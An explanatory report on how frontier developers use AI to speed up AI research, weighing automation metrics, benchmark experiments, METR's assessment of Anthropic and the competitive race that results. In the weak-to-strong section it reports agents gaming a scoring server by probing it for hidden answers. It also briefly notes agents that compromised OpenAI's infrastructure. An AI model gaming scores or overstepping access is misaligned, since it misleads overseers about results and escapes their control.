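# How using AI to speed up AI research intensifies the race between developers

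## What it means to use AI to build AI

A few companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three now use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write code, monitor training runs, look for bugs and grade the output of other models.

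Using AI to build AI could change how developers compete. A developer that stops to test a model loses ground to rivals that carry on, and it loses more ground per week if everyone's research is moving faster. This argument needs separate evidence that AI is speeding up AI research and that the extra speed makes competitive pressure harder to resist. AI could make research faster without changing any developer's willingness to wait. Companies also raced each other before their models could do any research, so pressure today doesn't by itself show that automation caused it.

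### How a frontier model is made

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in text and code. In this stage, called pretraining, they run vast amounts of both through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and adjust those numbers to improve its predictions. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a post that modern AI draws mostly on pretraining and that later techniques bring out what the model can do. Those techniques, called post-training, include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. How much each stage contributes to progress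 changes over time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), read Pachocki's figures as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, and that pretraining has improved again since then.

The main training run comes late in a long process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) lists the work around that run: researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that worked into the main run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest. The developer also tests the finished model for skill and danger, and decides whether to release it.

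AI companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Because of this internal deployment, a model can be speeding up work on its successor while outsiders are still judging the company by an older model.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, tries to list all the work involved. It sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI considered sorting by pretraining and post-training, but tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared under every heading. CSET and Anthropic use a coarser split between engineering (writing the code and keeping runs going) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting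 them). The hardest part of research to hand over to AI is judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

AI developers first used AI for engineering work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes staff pasting short code snippets from chatbots into their text editors in the years after 2023. Coding agents, which are models with tools for editing files, came next. Later agents can run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Developers also use models to filter training data and grade answers at massive scale. One employee of a frontier developer told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself.

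AI agents handle some research tasks much better than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In broader categories, the rates were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). OpenAI warns that changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate may explain part of the improvement over the year.

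Deciding what to do is still mostly human work. High-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output in OpenAI's September figures. Pretraining researchers said people came up with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). They described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

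### Help, automation, acceleration, self-improvement

"AI is building AI" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them often gets passed off as evidence for another.

In the mildest sense, using AI to build AI means that AI helps researchers. This is about a 2 on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. The natural measure is uplift, or how much more a person produces with AI help than without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median guess was that they produced about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate such gains.

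AI R&D automation goes further, with AI systems doing AI research and development work that people used to do. At level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, the system completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises; at level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. One common measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic gives a time horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The 12 hours refers to how long a person would need, not how long the model runs, and someone still has to notice when the model fails, which it does half the time on tasks of that length. Epoch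 AI objects that the underlying tests miss much of what makes research hard, such as managing five projects with no clear criterion for success. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that time horizons on real research work are far shorter.

AI R&D acceleration is the resulting change in how fast capabilities improve. It can be measured with a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model and is meant to stay comparable across models. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A faster rise doesn't by itself show that AI-assisted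 research caused it, because more computing power would also speed up progress.

AI developers can automate much of their work without speeding up their research, and they can also progress faster mainly for other reasons. Google DeepMind stated in its safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon that AI writes over 75% of the company's production code, but that it had seen no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Argon scored above the company's earlier trend, which Google attributed to investment and computing power. OpenAI says that its pretraining results improved steeply in 2026, but attributes this mainly to long-term research and compute, and only partly to automation.

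Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, explains why automating most of a process may speed it up much less than expected. The parts that haven't been sped up limit the overall pace. Suppose AI does the work that takes 80% of a project's hours ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would run only 5 times as fast. Anthropic says human code review has already become this kind of bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

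Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems improving the process that builds their successors, and it is full when no human involvement is needed. Anthropic reserves the term for full RSI, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor autonomously, and says that nobody has achieved this yet. OpenAI's November report defines RSI more broadly as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems", and by that definition some RSI is probably happening already. In October 2026 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* (2026). Later that month its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI", in an interview that Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* (2026) summarises.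 Both can be right, because the term is used loosely and Pichai also described self-improvement loops running alongside human researchers.

### Why people read the same facts differently

The idea of using AI to build AI long predates the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the early computer scientist I. J. Good considered a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

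Good's argument starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything. It is silent about the stretch before that, when machines do some of the work well and the rest badly, and this is the stretch that Toner and colleagues tried to map. They brought company researchers, forecasters, officials and academics together for a day and a half in July 2025 and found them talking past each other, because they carried different pictures of how automation proceeds. The report describes four:

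- In the explosion picture, AI does a growing fraction of the work, bottlenecks fall soon after they appear, and the boost to productivity goes from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
- In the fizzle picture, automation spreads in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities plateau.
- In the Amdahl picture, AI takes over coding and running experiments, while people still set the research programmes, and their pace limits everything.
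- In the expanding-pie picture, progress may be very rapid, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain away evidence against their view. In mid-2025, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which those who expected slow progress saw as a deep limitation and those who expected fast progress saw as a fixable tooling problem. If AI takes over more tasks, optimists see momentum, while sceptics reply that those tasks were the easy ones to specify and grade, and that progress is getting closer to a limit. The workshop concluded that data may not settle the disagreement in advance, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to predict or rule out.

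Google's figures, which came out more than a year after the workshop, fit this diagnosis well. AI writes three quarters of the code, but there has been no significant acceleration. The Amdahl picture predicts this result, though the early part of the explosion picture would look the same.

CSET's report uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field, which blurs the distinction between automation and acceleration. Under that definition, a company that automates much of its research without speeding it up has not automated AI R&D.

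### What the companies say they are aiming for

In an autumn 2025 livestream covered by The Information, Pachocki said OpenAI expected AI systems that work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had met the first goal. It defines an intern-level system as one that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced human days. The automated AI researcher due by March 2028 would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

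OpenAI wants that system to work under human supervision. It concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely, and in its November report it cautions against reading its measurements as "an intention to pursue full RSI". The distinction is real but small, because once a system picks its own questions and does the work, supervision is most of what separates it from full RSI.

Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It gives no date for full recursive self-improvement (RSI), but says this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It also says it would expect to slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

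Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a conference in Berkeley that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the core investment case behind the whole industry's capital spending, as Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* (2026). Sekhon added that current technology is far from achieving RSI and that AI revenue does not yet support the spending.

### The feedback loop

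Race dynamics are the way each developer's choice of speed over caution depends on what its rivals do or might do. Automated research could feed them in a circle:

1. Automation raises speed. AI systems take over research work and capabilities improve faster as a result. Tests on research tasks show what AI could take over, records from inside the companies show what it has taken over, and growth models work out how much speed should follow.
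2. Speed raises the cost of delay. If the frontier moves 14 index points a year, a developer that stands still for a month while its rivals carry on falls about 1.2 points behind. If the frontier moves twice as fast, the same month costs 2.3 points. Whether a gap of that size is worth taking risks to avoid depends on what the leader wins, which is a question for game theory.
3. The cost of delay reduces the time for checks and favours more automation, which leads back to step 1. Experiments with people in staged races bear on this step, and so do incident reports and the record of what companies did when speed and safety conflicted.

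In step 3, the safety margin shrinks. This margin is the time, testing and spare capacity a developer has to find and fix problems before it relies on a model or releases it. After agents compromised its infrastructure, OpenAI widened its margin in the summer of 2026 by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and tightening its research environments.

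Producing code now takes very little human time, but reading it carefully still takes a lot. Review therefore becomes the slow part of the process, and a company in a hurry will look to save time there. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to drive developers to automate as rapidly as they can, even if they dislike the effects. Their expectation is informed but not based on measurement.

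Automation can also increase the margin of safety. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read proposed changes to its code. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher can work on safety as well as capability. Pachocki accepts that AI will probably help with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but he doubts that alignment will progress fast enough to match the full potential acceleration in pretraining. Safety therefore depends a lot on how developers use the time that AI saves them.

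Steps 2 and 3 may happen without a real speed-up. Google has found no significant acceleration in its own research, but if its executives believe that OpenAI or Anthropic has sped up, waiting looks as risky to them as if it were true. Each company can see its own records, but only what its rivals choose to publish.

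## Tests of how well AI systems do AI research

The most direct way to find out how much AI research a model can take over is to give it research tasks and grade the results. Models do far better when someone has already defined what counts as success.

### Research with a fixed score

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4x speedup.

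Anthropic warns that this result doesn't mean Claude can make the company's real training runs 52 times faster, because the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Code that expert engineers have already tuned for months would presumably leave much less room for improvement. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all faced the same task. The comparison with people is incomplete, because it gives the time a person needs to reach a 4x speedup but not how much speedup that person would achieve in a week.

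An experiment from April 2026 gave the agents more freedom. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. The researchers chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed the experiments.

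The score was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0.23 then means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. The comparison favored the agents because they had far more working hours and could submit unlimited answers to the scoring server, which let them fit their methods to the test.

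The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking the score each time. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

The agents' methods worked less well outside the original task. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's plainer account of the same project, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on new maths data and 0.47 on new coding data. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's account calls this the agents' most effective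 method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task. They suspect that a better way of reading the model's preferences might have made it work. They also concede that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

### Whether the same agents can speed up safety work

If AI speeds up work on capabilities but not work on safety, developers' safety margins will shrink. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could help with safety work. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training.

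Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read about earlier methods, wrote a plan as a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip used for AI training. A separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept back another benchmark to check whether the fixes generalised.

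Anthropic reports that the agents' fixes closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the original model on the benchmark that the agents hadn't seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods, giving each of them up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven problems for which there was one, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The size of the agents' lead also depends heavily on which human result is used for comparison. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the 20% is an average over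 six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat any of this as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents find promising methods and people refine them.

The next experiment was closer to AI building its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried over 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%. This is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

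Chen and colleagues warn that automated safety work may progress more slowly than capability work. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each attempt took half an hour. But some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so studying them would require many long runs. Other failures have no benchmark yet, so agents would have no score to improve.

Automated alignment research could also mislead developers, which would be worse than slow progress. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated research on those tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and a developer might then wrongly conclude that its next model is safe. In a race, this false confidence would remove one of the few reasons to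 wait.

### Open-ended research questions

Most AI research doesn't come with a score to improve. A researcher has to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle the question and when to start again. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question from an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

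They did this for two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables receives data that no longer resembles its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 in API credits, money for GPUs and full access to a computer and the web.

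The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. They found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and the literature reviews impressed them. The agents also handled the engineering, fixing broken GPU environments, running hundreds of experiments and compiling complete papers. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

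The agents' trouble started when they tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, got weak results and gave up on those hypotheses. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist, and spent the remaining days supporting that claim. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

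Feedback from AI reviewers didn't help the agents much. One reviewer was a copy of the model that could see only the finished paper. It never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The experiments needed to be redesigned, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even though both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. They also lost track of their instructions as the work went on, and both papers ran over the conference's page limit.

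Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, and saw many of the same failures. GPT-5.6 Sol mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, using up $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. But it did find and use a dataset with a real shift, which Opus had mostly failed to do.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI has also released GPT-6 Astra since the study. The study is therefore weak evidence about what the best models can do now, but better evidence that a model can be very good at running experiments and still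 be unable to work out what to do when they fail.

### Choosing the next step

Research judgment also shows up in smaller decisions, which are easier to test in bulk. Anthropic reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, gave different Claude models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's.

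The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. These numbers would be misleading on their own, because Anthropic chose moments when the person's decision left room for improvement. On another 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This result makes it less likely that the judge simply favours Claude's suggestions.

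A model with these results is still far from replacing the researcher. If every decision belongs to one of these two groups, and the 64% and 20% rates apply to the same model, that model would beat the person on half of all decisions only if people went wrong in about 68% of them. The rise from 51% to 64% is still progress, and a model that is good at spotting detours could help a researcher even if it shouldn't direct the research.

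### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

Researchers may misjudge how much faster AI makes them, so asking them is risky, though much easier than running a test. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Researchers at METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

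The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The gap between the speedup people believed they got and the measured result is more useful. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than the slowdown.

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI than without it, and the new developers 4% less (METR, 2026). The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

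By then, AI had become so popular with developers that it was making the experiment less reliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and these were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Tasks also became harder to time because people worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its figures show, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the new data suggest "material acceleration".

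Even accurate reports of time saved can overstate how much AI contributes to research. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, because this can differ from how much faster they worked. Suppose a researcher uses AI to spend an hour building a dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week. If the researcher wouldn't have bothered to build it without AI, the dashboard may have added very little to the research. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in its poll could be inaccurate and could also overstate AI's contribution in this way.

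### How much depends on research judgment

AI agents can now do most of the execution in these tests: writing and fixing code, searching the literature, running experiments and improving a method against a fixed score. They can also suggest sensible first ideas. People still had to choose the problem and build a score that was hard to cheat. Without a score, the agents were poor at judging whether their evidence was good enough or when to change their approach.

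People disagree about how much this gap holds back AI development. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents without good judgment could still speed up most of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

Wen and colleagues question whether agents need good taste in ideas at all if they can try enough of them. Trying many ideas worked in their experiment because each training run took less than two hours and the agents got a score immediately. The approach is much less promising for ideas whose benefits only show up in very large training runs. No developer can afford hundreds of those runs, so someone has to choose which ideas to try.

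## Measurements from inside the AI companies

AI companies' internal records are more direct evidence of AI R&D acceleration than any benchmark, since benchmarks test agents on prepared tasks. The records can show how much real research agents have taken over and whether models now improve faster as a result. However, the companies decide what to count and how much of it to publish.

Anthropic has published a good deal, and in autumn 2026 it also let METR review much of its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

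### Lines of code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic's system for tracing who wrote what has gaps, and some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude come from automatic code generators rather than people.

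Anthropic also measures the volume of code, because a share can't show whether anyone is working faster. The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of just suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

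Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. An argument of this kind could use a textbook model in which output equals code^s × other work^(1−s), where s is the importance of code. If other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output when s is one third, and about 2.8 times when s is one half.

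Kwa assumes that a line of code today is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025. If Claude needs twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the gain in the first example drops from 2 to about 1.6. Others at METR disagree with his modelling and his conclusion. He says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

Staff at Anthropic don't fully agree on how good Claude's code is, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. The company also tracks how often a coding session clearly succeeds without the user correcting Claude. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A copy of Claude judges the sessions, and Anthropic warns that changes in what people ask for can move the rate in the short term.

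Some of the new code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists the fixes among the jobs that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so it would be a mistake to count them as four years of extra research.

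In the March 2026 poll that produced its fourfold estimate, Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking research staff about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This helps only if staff answered the question as asked, and Anthropic suspects that many didn't think through its subtleties.

### Research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. A person still supervises the work that Claude leads. The figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which relies on ratings by the company's own models. If those models overrate Claude's part in the work, the index is too high.

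Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolated the steep rise in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. That projection relies on only six months of data, and the index measures only automation. If the work that isn't yet automated limits the speed of research, Claude could lead most of Anthropic's research without the company's models improving much faster.

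OpenAI's claim in September 2026 that it had reached its "automated research intern" goal has a similar weakness, because OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged for itself that it had met it. The success rates it reported for different kinds of task make the claim easier to assess. But they show which jobs agents can finish, not how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

### METR's assessment

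METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) directly examines the speed of progress. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to the German translation of their report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic gave them data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of AI speedup and its forecasts for future models. They also interviewed Anthropic employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free usage and access to their models.

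METR considered a marked acceleration unlikely on its face, because research tends to yield less as the easy gains run out and AI progress depends heavily on growing computing power. For the pace to jump, some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe the pace had jumped. Their best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times, and members of its team still disagreed.

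The main public evidence is a graph of scores over time on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rate of progress is how fast the scores rise, and METR found that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's progress over the past year would have taken 18 months at the old pace if the low end is right, and nearly three years if the high end is.

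But METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for the ratio, may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration. If a normal pace for those years would have been 20% higher than METR measured, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

### Why METR credits AI

Anthropic was already using more computing power every year before October 2025, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

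Changes other than AI use could have started the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, a lot of new data or a big research breakthrough can't account for how long it has lasted. A single breakthrough should raise the scores once, after which they would improve at about the old rate. Staff have been using AI more and more, which fits a lasting change better. METR still lists non-AI causes as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration.

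METR thinks these other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

This 80% is a share of the increase, not of all progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI's additional help accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it the pace would be about 1.2. On this simple reading, that help makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. AI's full contribution could be larger, because researchers were already getting some help from Claude before October 2025.

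METR's interviews and surveys suggested a bigger effect, with AI alone doubling the pace. Staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people and less from fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. The staff's account fits the last section's tests well, since agents that can't be trusted to direct a project can still run its experiments.

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it may have missed an important one.

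### Why staff report a twelvefold gain

Anthropic's employees give much higher numbers than METR does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with another model, Claude Mythos 5.

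METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and METR's trial with software developers had shown that people can badly misjudge such gains even right after finishing the task. An informal poll may also attract the people most excited about the new model.

Even an accurate answer would describe one person's work, not the company's progress. Researchers who write code twelve times as fast still have to wait for chips to run their experiments and for colleagues to decide which results matter. A twelvefold gain per person and a twofold gain in the pace of progress could both be true if each improvement in a model takes more research than the one before. The twelvefold figure is therefore not evidence that Anthropic is developing AI twelve times as fast.

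### What the index leaves out

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because the benchmarks in the AECI mostly have verifiable answers. Such tasks are also the easiest to train on, since reinforcement learning needs a score. A developer could therefore double its pace on benchmarks while improving much more slowly at research judgment, which agents lacked when they had to run a whole project. METR says it is even less certain how the acceleration carries over to broader, less clearly defined tasks.

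The index can also err in the other direction. METR found cases in which AECI growth had understated the growth in models' real-world effects, and saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. A line fitted to a whole year of data would partly hide a change in the last few months of that year.

### Models the public hasn't seen

The doubling is hard to see in released models. Epoch AI's public index has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024. Mowshowitz grants that, looking only at public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept the same pace.

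The unreleased models make that case much weaker. METR's graph includes three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The public knew little about them, though Anthropic had disclosed in August that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). In the system card released with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9, because it could include newer models.

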